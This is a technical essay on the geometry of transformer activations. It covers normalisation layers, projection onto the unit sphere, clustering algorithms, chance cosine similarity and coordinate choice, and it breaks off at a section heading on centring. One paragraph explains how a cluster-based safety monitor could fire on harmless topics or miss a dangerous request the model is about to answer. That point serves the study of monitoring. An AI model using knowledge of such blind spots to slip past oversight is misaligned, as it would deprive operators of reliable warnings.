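# Transformer activations on the unit sphere, and what their clusters show about representations

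## Activations, normalisation layers and clusters: the background

A transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers can study which activations lie close together and whether they form groups, or clusters. Before looking for clusters, researchers often divide each activation by its length, meaning its distance from the origin, which places every point on the unit sphere, a sphere of radius one.

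People disagree about what a cluster of activations on the unit sphere shows. The activations may come from inputs with similar meanings, or from inputs to which the model is about to respond in similar ways. The cluster may also result from the architecture, the data or the clustering method, in which case it is little evidence of similar meanings or responses. To weigh these views, one needs to know how a model builds an activation, how the model changes the activation's length, and how a clustering algorithm groups activations.

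### The path of one token

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a transformer first looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a learned table with one row of $d$ numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. The width $d$ is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The row for the last token, "of", becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream, a vector that holds the sum of the embedding and every layer's output so far. The layers communicate only through this stream. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which stresses that the stream does no processing itself.

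Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention part takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions, so at "of" it can bring in something from "Eiffel" and "Tower". Its MLP part (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and Norm is a rescaling step, then in most current models

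$$a_\ell = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad m_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)),$$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

(Attention also receives the normalised vectors of the earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which turns them into probabilities:

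$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)).$$

This is the next-token distribution, and for the Eiffel Tower prompt a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". By the last layer, the vector that began as a representation of "of" has to encode the prediction "Paris". Activations from the first layers mostly reflect the current token, while those from the last layers have to encode the prediction, so the layer a researcher chooses affects what the clusters could represent.

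### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to a vector

Norm in these formulas stands for one of two operations. The older one is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For an activation $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}.$$

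Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and bias.

Leave $g$ and $b$ aside for a moment. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe what remains as three steps. The mean $\mu$ is the dot product of $x$ with $\mathbf{1}$, divided by $d$, so $\mu\mathbf{1}$ is exactly the part of $x$ that points along the all-ones vector. Subtracting it removes that part and leaves a vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the length of this remaining vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore brings the vector to length one and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$ in a single operation:

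$$\frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\lVert x - \mu\mathbf{1} \rVert}.$$

Whatever went in, the result lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ within the flat subspace perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero, so the points land a hair inside the sphere.)

RMSNorm drops the subtraction. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as

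$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Before the gain is applied, RMSNorm only rescales the vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, keeping its direction. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that LayerNorm succeeded because of the rescaling, not the subtraction of the mean. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, so it takes less computation, and it trained about as well as LayerNorm on tasks such as translation. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls RMSNorm the de facto standard.

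For example, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, from the vector (1, 2, 6) to get (−2, −1, 3), then rescales this to about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). RMSNorm rescales the original vector without subtracting the mean, giving about (0.27, 0.54, 1.62). Both results have length $\sqrt{3}$. Doubling the original vector to (2, 4, 12) changes neither result, because neither operation is affected by a change in length alone.

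The subtraction changes the direction a great deal in this example, but usually very little in real models. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between each residual-stream vector and the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$. In six models the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, so there was almost nothing along $\mathbf{1}$ to remove. In GPT-2 XL the average was about 101 degrees, but even at that angle the component along $\mathbf{1}$ accounts for only about 4% of the squared length. For most purposes, one can therefore treat both operations as a projection onto a sphere around the origin.

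### The learned gain

The gain $g$ slightly distorts the sphere by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor, which stretches the sphere along some axes and squeezes it along others. The result is an ellipsoid, as Riechers (2024) works out in detail in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*. LayerNorm's bias then shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin. *LayerRoPE* (2026) cites earlier work in which unusually large gains appear at the same coordinates in every layer.

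Stretching coordinates by different amounts changes the angles between vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a gain of 3 on the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues compared the stream vectors of Llama-3-8B with their normalised versions and found average angles of about 20 degrees before the attention part and 25 degrees before the MLP. The model uses RMSNorm, and dividing a vector by its RMS doesn't change its direction, so the gain must cause the whole rotation.

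Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the gain can be folded into the matrix multiplication that follows it. The points then stay on the sphere, and the stretching becomes part of the next layer. The model's output is the same either way, but we should be careful about speaking of "the" angle between two activations. Every attention head and every MLP multiplies the vector by its own matrices, so each uses its own distorted version of the geometry.

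### The copy, the stream and the analyst's sphere

In most models, the residual stream does not lie on a sphere. The equations above apply Norm to a copy of the stream, which the layer takes as input, and add the layer's output to the unscaled $h_{\ell-1}$. This arrangement, called the pre-norm design, does not fix the length of the stream itself. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes a transformer as moving word particles along the surface of a sphere. That description fits the normalised copies, and one of the paper's diagrams pairs each point on the sphere with an un-normalised counterpart in the stream.

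The original transformer of 2017 worked differently. Its order, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) sets out, was sub-layer, addition, normalisation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{LayerNorm}(h + f(h)),$$

where $f$ is the attention or MLP part. In this post-norm design the stream itself does pass through the normalisation each time. Designers moved away from it because its gradients (the signals that adjust the weights in training) tended to explode, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard.

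The price of pre-norm is a stream that can grow. Each layer adds another vector and nothing brings the total back, a drawback that *SiameseNorm* (2026) lists among the design's main limitations. The measurements by Gupta and colleagues show how far the two lengths can differ. In GPT-J 6B, an open model of width 4,096, the average stream vector had length 111 and the longest 4,758. The normalised copies that attention read had an average length of 49 and a maximum of 71. In Llama-3-8B the stream averaged only 12, with a maximum of 549, and the copies averaged 29, so there the model lengthens a typical vector. (Without the gain, all the copies in both models would have length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, give or take the tiny constant.)

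Doubling a residual stream vector doesn't change the next layer's output, because the layer normalises its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore calls residual magnitude "close to free in the forward direction". Magnitude still has some effect, because the layer's output is added to the original vector and turns a longer vector less. Nothing is added after the last layer, so with RMSNorm the direction of $h_L$ alone determines the next-token distribution.

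Some recent designs keep the stream on a sphere. Zhang, Su and colleagues replace the plain addition with a rotation that leaves the vector's length unchanged, and their design reached a lower loss than ordinary pre-norm on small GPT-style models of up to 36 layers. A pre-norm model does not hold the stream's length fixed, so a researcher who puts its stream activations on the unit sphere is applying a rescaling that the model never applies to the stream itself.

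Unit-sphere normalisation replaces $x$ with $x / \lVert x \rVert$. Apart from a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, this is RMSNorm without the gain, so it is a reasonable choice because it keeps roughly the information that the next layer could use. Many researchers first subtract an average activation, which is called centring. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does both, and computes the centre from a sample of the activations under study. Centring subtracts a whole vector that depends on the dataset, whereas the subtraction in LayerNorm removes a single number, the mean of the vector's own entries.

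| Operation | Where it happens | What it subtracts | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | in the model, on the copy a layer reads | the mean of the vector's own entries | $\sqrt{d}$, before gain and bias |
| RMSNorm | in the model, on the copy a layer reads | nothing | $\sqrt{d}$, before the gain |
| Unit-sphere normalisation | in the analysis | nothing | 1 |
| Centring, then unit-sphere normalisation | in the analysis | an average activation from a dataset | 1 |

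### How algorithms form clusters

Once the activations are on the sphere, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations. A clustering algorithm then sets the boundaries between groups.

The most familiar clustering algorithm is k-means. The analyst picks a number $k$, and the algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points (the centroid), and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ clusters from any data. For example, points scattered evenly over a sphere have no clusters in the ordinary sense, but k-means with $k = 64$ will still divide them into 64 patches. *FLEx* (2026), which uses k-means to sort a model's errors into types, chooses the $k$ beyond which adding clusters does little to reduce the spread within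 them. Rules of this kind choose $k$ without establishing whether the data has clusters in the ordinary sense.

The forum post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* applies k-means with $k = 64$ to a million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after centring them and scaling them to length one. It then keeps splitting each cluster in two until there are 2,048. Many of the groups are easy to recognise, such as place names, or nouns that split further into physical and abstract things. But k-means with $k = 2$ divides a cluster even if the data have no natural division. When a cluster of verbs is split, for example, "is", "was", "are" and "be" turn up on both sides.

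Leader clustering goes through the activations one by one, using a distance threshold to group them. The first activation becomes an exemplar, a real activation that stands for its group. Each later one joins the nearest exemplar if it is within the threshold and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The number of clusters depends on the data and the threshold. For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B-it, Rumbelow's version of the method gave 226 regions at a loose threshold and 18,674 at a tight one. The order of the data also matters, because whichever activation comes first becomes the exemplar. Like k-means, leader clustering divides points into clusters even when they are evenly spread and have no natural groups.

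HDBSCAN finds clusters where points are densely packed. It estimates the density of points around each activation, raises the required density step by step, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of densities. It labels the remaining points "noise", so it is the only one of these algorithms that can leave most of a dataset unclustered. The analyst still sets the minimum cluster size, and if it is too low, chance clumps can count as clusters.

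### Two readings of a cluster

On the shared-meaning reading, activations cluster because their inputs mean similar things. On the shared-behaviour reading, they cluster because the model will respond to them in similar ways. Two pairs of prompts separate these ideas:

- "For breakfast she ate a" and "For breakfast she ate an" mean the same. The first calls for a word like "banana" and the second for one like "apple", so the two next-token distributions should barely overlap.
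- "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The name of the Trojan prince who carried off Helen was" have nothing to do with each other. Both call for "Paris".

If activations cluster by meaning, the last-token activations of the breakfast prompts should be close together and those of the "Paris" prompts should not. If they cluster by next token, the reverse should hold. The shared-behaviour reading also requires specifying which behaviour is meant. The two "Paris" prompts share a next token, but their longer continuations differ, since one goes on to discuss a city and the other the Trojan War. Refusing a request is a different kind of behaviour, which extends over a whole answer.

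Ordinary text seldom distinguishes the two readings like this. In Goodfire's *manifold steering* demonstration with Meta's Llama, the activations for the days of the week form seven clusters in a circle, and the model's output probabilities have the same circular layout. Tuesday and Wednesday are close in meaning, and the model also treats them alike. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied zones of the residual stream in which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. It reports that similar prompts fall within the same zone and that activations from one zone lead to similar next-token predictions. Results of this kind fit both readings equally well, and they are much more common than tests on prompts like the breakfast pair.

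What a cluster reflects matters to anyone who uses clusters to monitor a model. Suppose an operator finds a cluster full of requests for help with weapons and sets an alarm for any new activation that lands in it. If the cluster reflects meaning, the alarm responds to the topic, so it will go off for a military historian and won't show whether the model is going to help. If the cluster reflects a coming refusal, the alarm will miss the case the operator fears most, a dangerous request that the model is about to answer as if it were harmless. If the boundary is an accident of $k$ or of the sample, the alarm may behave differently when someone rebuilds the clusters.

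A detector that separates harmful prompts from benign ones may be responding to harmful topics or to signs that the model is about to refuse. Rumbelow found that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B already grouped some harmful prompts by topic before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. After tuning, at the best-separated layers, 99% of the harmful prompts in Gemma and all of them in Llama fell into regions that contained no benign prompts. A tuned model both recognises harmful requests and usually refuses them, so the two kinds of detector would score almost the same on these prompts.

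## How projection onto the unit sphere changes distances and neighbours

Unit-sphere normalisation removes one number from each activation, its norm. Clustering algorithms work from the distances between activations, and a difference in norm can make up most of the distance between two activations, so removing the norms can change which activations are neighbours.

### Distance as norms plus an angle

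Suppose that activations $x$ and $y$ have norms $r$ and $s$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Multiplying out the squared distance gives the law of cosines:

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = r^2 + s^2 - 2rs\cos\theta .$$

A rearrangement separates the effect of the norms from the effect of the angle:

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = (r - s)^2 + 2rs\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $y$ is the sum of a term that depends only on the gap between their norms and a term that depends on the angle, multiplied by both norms. If $x$ is ten times as long as $y$, the distance between them is between 9 and 11 times the norm of $y$, whatever the angle, so most of it comes from the gap between the norms.

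On the unit sphere $r = s = 1$, so the first term vanishes:

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta).$$

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance on the unit sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 1.26 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 |
| −1 | 180° | 2 |

On the unit sphere, the angle and the distance between two activations both rise as their cosine falls, so a nearest-neighbour search ranks neighbours in the same order whichever of the three measures the analyst uses. Thresholds still need converting. For example, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45.

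This equivalence holds for points on the sphere but not for their averages. The centroid of several different unit vectors lies inside the sphere, and it gets shorter as the vectors spread out. Ordinary k-means measures distance to this centroid, so its length affects the result. For example, an activation might have a cosine of 0.6 to each of two centroids, one of length 0.9 (a tight cluster) and one of length 0.5 (a loose one). Its squared distances to them are 0.73 and 0.65, so k-means assigns it to the loose cluster even though the angles are equal. Spherical k-means avoids this by rescaling each centroid to length one. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) uses this version to group activations from a model's last layer.

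### When neighbours change places

Three points in a plane are enough to show a change of neighbours. Let $a = (10, 0)$, $b = (1, 0)$ and $c = (9, 4)$.

| Pair | Distance before normalisation | Distance on the unit sphere |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 9.00 | 0 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 4.12 | 0.415 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 8.94 | 0.415 |

Before normalisation, $c$ is the nearest neighbour of both $a$ and $b$, though only by a small margin for $b$. On the sphere, $a$ and $b$ become the same point, (1, 0), while $c$ moves to about (0.91, 0.41), so $a$ and $b$ are now each other's nearest neighbours. This change is right only if the tenfold difference in norm carried nothing of interest, which a later section considers.

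In general, take an activation $x$ of norm $r$ and ask which of two candidates is closer to it: $y$, with norm $s$ and cosine $\alpha$ to $x$, or $z$, with norm $t$ and cosine $\beta$. The term $r^2$ appears in both squared distances and cancels, so $y$ is closer when

$$s^2 - 2rs\alpha \;<\; t^2 - 2rt\beta .$$

If the candidates have equal norms, the condition reduces to $\alpha > \beta$, and normalisation doesn't change their order, even if $x$ is much longer or shorter than they are. Mudarisov and colleagues confirm in their derivations that the order can change only if the candidates' norms differ.

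When $x$ is very short, the terms containing $r$ nearly vanish, so the shorter candidate is closer in raw distance, almost regardless of direction. When $x$ is very long, those terms dominate and the candidate with the larger dot product is closer, which favours long candidates.

A difference in norm can also add as much distance as a difference in angle. A candidate that points exactly along $x$ but is half as long lies at distance $r/2$, so a second candidate as long as $x$ is closer if it is within 29 degrees of $x$. If the first candidate's norm differs from that of $x$ by only 8%, the second has to be within about 4.6 degrees. How much normalisation rearranges the neighbours therefore depends on how widely the norms vary.

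Mudarisov and colleagues compared Euclidean and cosine distance in six real models. They ran 1,024 passages of 256 tokens through each model and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. They called the activation after the final layer the passage's endpoint. At each earlier layer, they counted how many of the other 1,023 passages' endpoints were closer to a passage's activation than its own endpoint was. In five of the six models, hundreds were closer by Euclidean distance through much of the network's depth. The count often fell at an earlier layer when they used cosine distance.

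The rule for a short $x$ likely explains this. If early activations are much shorter than the endpoints, then any endpoint shorter than a passage's own will tend to be closer to that passage's early activations than its own endpoint is. For an average passage, about half of the other 1,023 endpoints are shorter.

In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, activations turned towards their endpoints while the Euclidean distance hardly changed. This can happen when an activation's norm grows as the angle shrinks. For example, an activation might have 0.2 times its endpoint's norm and a cosine of 0.1 with the endpoint, then some layers later have 0.8 times the endpoint's norm and a cosine of 0.4. The distance equals the endpoint's norm in both layers, although the angle has shrunk from 84 to 66 degrees. A plot of the raw distance alone would not show this change.

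### Growth across layers

The norm usually grows with depth, though by very different amounts in different models. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) reports that the average norm rises more than 100-fold across the layers of GPT-2. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (Shin, 2026) measures the norm at the last token of 36 prompts in three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the embedding layer, every norm was below 1.11. By layer 24, the median was 19.0 in EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and 28.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the median was 40.8 at layer 7 and 547.3 at layer 28, the last layer.

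*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face library, which many researchers use to collect activations, applies the final RMSNorm before it returns the last layer's activations for Qwen2 and Llama models. A last-layer norm collected this way is the norm of the activations after normalisation and gain, so it doesn't measure how much the stream has grown. If Shin's 547.3 came from that output, the actual growth is larger or smaller than the figure implies, by an unknown amount.

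Growth follows from the way layers write to the stream. When a layer adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$,

$$\lVert h + u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot u .$$

An update $u$ at right angles to the residual stream still adds $\lVert u \rVert^2$ to the stream's squared norm. The norm falls only when the update points far enough backwards, and Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that this is unlikely to happen consistently in high-dimensional space. They designed a model in which a layer's influence does not depend on the stream's norm. In their experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times as large as those of the new model.

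Growth in the stream's norm also weakens the effect of later layers. A perpendicular update of length 10 turns a stream of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by less than 6. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the stream's norm in Llama 3.1 70B grew faster than the layers' outputs on ten school mathematics problems. Layers in the second half, except for the last few, therefore changed the stream much less in relative terms. A cosine near 1 between two consecutive late layers may thus reflect a long stream rather than a small update.

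The placement of the normalisation steps also affects growth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with three arrangements and tracked the variance of the activations, which is the squared norm divided by $d$ when the mean is near zero:

- In post-norm models, which normalise the stream itself, the variance stayed roughly constant with depth.
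- In pre-norm models it grew exponentially once training was under way.
- In "peri-norm" models, which normalise both the input and the output of each attention and MLP part, it grew roughly linearly. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use this arrangement.

Activation norms tend to grow exponentially with depth in pre-norm models, but not in all of them. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the norm stays fairly stable for the first three-quarters of the layers and then rises sharply.

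Growth of this size makes raw distances from different layers hard to compare. Suppose every activation keeps its direction between layer 10 and layer 20 but triples in norm. All the distances triple too, but each activation keeps the same nearest neighbours. A leader-clustering threshold of 5 would produce more clusters at layer 20 than at layer 10, and an analyst might mistake this for the model making finer distinctions. On the unit sphere, distances range from 0 to 2 at every layer, which removes this error. The layers may still differ in how tightly their directions bunch together, so the same threshold may not be equally strict at every layer.

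### Variation between tokens

Norms also vary within a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this in seven models, three-quarters of the way through the layers, on ten collections of text. Their measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
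|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

The effect of normalisation depends more on the choice of tokens than on the choice of model. When only the last token of each prompt in a Llama or Qwen model is clustered, the norms differ by 6 to 9%, so normalisation mostly reorders neighbours that were nearly tied. It can change the clusters completely when every token is included.

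Gemma 2 is the exception among last tokens. The variation in its norms also depends heavily on the text, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this is because Gemma 2 normalises layer outputs. Kim and colleagues associate the same arrangement with gentler growth across layers, so a model can have modest growth across layers and still have very uneven norms within a layer.

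The very large figures for all prompt tokens come largely from a few positions. If one token in a hundred has 100 times the norm of the rest, the coefficient of variation is 495%, even when the other ninety-nine norms are identical. The first token is the usual outlier. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, almost ten times the norms of other tokens. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, so a transformer doesn't need this jump to process a first token.

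*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how such outliers appear and disappear. One or two early MLP blocks write extreme values into the residual streams of a few tokens, mainly the first token and delimiters. The values persist because the layers in between add far smaller amounts, until one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear at the second of 32 layers and disappear at the thirty-first. How the outlier norms change between their appearance and disappearance varies by model family. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 and Mistral the norms keep growing after they first appear, while in Qwen3 they peak sharply at the layer where they first appear.

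Clustering raw activations will separate tokens with very large norms from the rest because of their norms alone. If the first token in a sequence has norm 3,600 and an ordinary token has norm 400, the distance between them is between 3,200 and 4,000, whatever they represent. K-means minimises the total squared distance to centroids, and giving a few of these outliers their own centroid reduces that total a lot. Normalisation removes the difference in norm, but the outliers still have unusual directions because their extreme values are concentrated in a few coordinates.

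### Chance similarity in thousands of dimensions

After normalisation, an analyst needs to know what counts as a high cosine. Almost all pairs of random directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, so intuition from two or three dimensions is unreliable.

The spread of chance cosines follows from a short symmetry argument. Choose two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and rotate the space until the first lies along the first axis. Their cosine is now the first entry of the second vector. That entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Hence

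$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] = 0, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } \cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

For $d = 3$, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58, so a cosine of 0.2 is common by chance. For $d = 4096$, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. About 99.7% of random pairs then have cosines between −0.047 and 0.047, so they are within 2.7 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of one at least that large is below $e^{-d(0.2)^2/2}$, which is less than $10^{-35}$. Among a million random directions (about 500 billion pairs), the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.11.

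Two activations can be 78 degrees apart and still be far more similar than expected by chance.

Distances concentrate in the same way. Random points on the sphere are nearly all about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart. For a given random point, the nearest of a million others would be at about 1.36 and the farthest at about 1.47, so the nearest neighbour is barely nearer than any other point. A clustering algorithm such as k-means will still divide random data into clusters, but the boundaries depend on these tiny differences.

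The baseline of zero assumes that directions spread evenly over the sphere, and those of real activations do not. Mudarisov and colleagues use a simple model in which all activations share one direction $m$:

$$x_i = \rho\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; v_i ,$$

where $m$ has length one and each $v_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Two such activations have a cosine of $\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2)\,v_i \cdot v_j$, which averages $\rho^2$ instead of 0. If the shared direction accounts for only a fifth of the squared length, then $\rho^2 = 0.2$. The cosine that looked astronomically unlikely is now what an unrelated pair would have on average. (Centring is meant to remove a shared offset of this kind.)

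Uneven variation also changes the baseline, even without an offset. If the activations vary mostly within 100 of their 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of chance cosines is about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so a cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from the mean. Mudarisov and colleagues tested the assumption that activations are spread evenly over the sphere. They fitted five kinds of distribution to the endpoints and used each to predict how many other endpoints would be closer than a passage's own endpoint by cosine distance. The uniform distribution on the sphere gave the worst predictions in five of the six models.

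A safer baseline is the typical cosine between unrelated activations from the same model and layer. Song and Zhong averaged the activations within each text sequence, subtracted the overall mean, and compared sequences from the same document with sequences from different ones. In GPT-2, on web text, the average cosines were 0.44 within documents and 0.10 between them. In Llama 2, on Wikipedia text, they were 0.60 and 0.47. A cosine of 0.47 would therefore point to a close relationship in the GPT-2 data, but it is the average for different documents in the Llama 2 data.

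### The angle depends on the coordinates

Everything so far has taken the ordinary dot product for granted. But a model's outputs don't always determine the angles between its internal vectors. Return to $a = (10, 0)$ and $c = (9, 4)$, which are 24 degrees apart. Suppose that the next layer reads them by computing $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Now multiply every second coordinate by 10 and divide $w_2$ by 10. The layer computes the same results as before, since for $c$

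$$9w_1 + 4w_2 = 9w_1 + 40 \cdot \frac{w_2}{10} .$$

However, the vectors are now (10, 0) and (9, 40), which are 77 degrees apart. More generally, for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing each vector $x$ with $Mx$ and each reading matrix $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ leaves the product $Wx$ unchanged. Vectors that pointed the same way still do, but other angles can change, and so can a vector's nearest neighbour.

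Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) made this point about recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied linear models that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, and predict a user's interest from the dot product. One common training objective is unchanged by multiplying each coordinate of the user vectors by its own factor and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by that factor. Training therefore does not determine these factors, and the cosines between items are arbitrary. With one permissible choice of factors, every item is similar only to itself. Under a second objective, which penalises the size of the two sets of vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which does not affect cosines.

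Transformers have some of this freedom, but less than the linear models do. The clearest case is the learned gain. Folding it into the next weight matrix keeps the outputs the same but changes the normalised copies. The change is large in Llama-3-8B, where the gain turns vectors by 20 to 25 degrees on average. Two researchers who record "the input to layer 12" from the same model can therefore find different neighbours if only one of their software libraries folds the gain into the weights.

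The coordinates of the residual stream are less arbitrary, so the objection of Steck and colleagues applies only in part. RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean norm, which an arbitrary $M$ would change by different factors for different activations. Unless the normalisation step also changes, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling keep the outputs the same, and all of these preserve cosines. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also discourages uneven rescaling. However, using the Euclidean norm to set a scale does not mean that the model uses the Euclidean angle to measure similarity. Attention compares activations through learned matrices, and the model never computes the plain cosine between two stream vectors.

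At the output, a token's score is the dot product of the final normalised activation with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. This is not equivalent to cosine similarity, because the rows differ in length. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found that the rows in Llama-2-70B have a mean norm of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Ignoring the gain, the normalised activation has length $\sqrt{8192}$, or about 90. If two tokens' rows each have a cosine of 0.1 with it, but one row has the mean norm and the other is one standard deviation longer, their scores are about 13.8 and 15.8. The second token is then roughly eight times as probable, even though the cosines are equal.

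Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a way to choose the metric in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from the same problem: the softmax probabilities do not determine the dot product between unembedding rows. They then ask for a dot product that makes two concepts perpendicular whenever one can vary without the other, as a word's language can vary independently of its gender. Under some further assumptions, this leads to what they call the causal inner product,

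$$\langle w, w' \rangle_C = w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w' ,$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are unembedding rows and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rows across the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, directions for independent concepts came out mostly perpendicular under this product. The ordinary dot product did nearly as well there but failed in Gemma-2B, so success with plain cosines in one model is weak evidence that they will work in another.

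There is also direct evidence that plain cosines carry information about outputs. For each passage, Mudarisov and colleagues grouped the endpoints of the other passages by their most probable next token. In all six models, a group tended to lie farther from the passage's own endpoint in cosine distance when the group's token was less probable after that passage. The ordinary coordinates are evidently not arbitrary in practice, although the association explains only part of the variation in outputs.

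For final-layer activations $y$ and $y'$, the matching form of the causal inner product is $y^\top \Sigma\, y'$. This equals the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the token scores computed from $y$ and those computed from $y'$. The corresponding "cosine" is the correlation between the two lists of scores, and it stays the same under any change of coordinates. But the metric measures similarity of prediction by definition. Clusters found with it will group activations with similar next-token scores, so they are not independent evidence for the shared-behaviour reading.

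## Shared offsets and outlier coordinates: why centring matters

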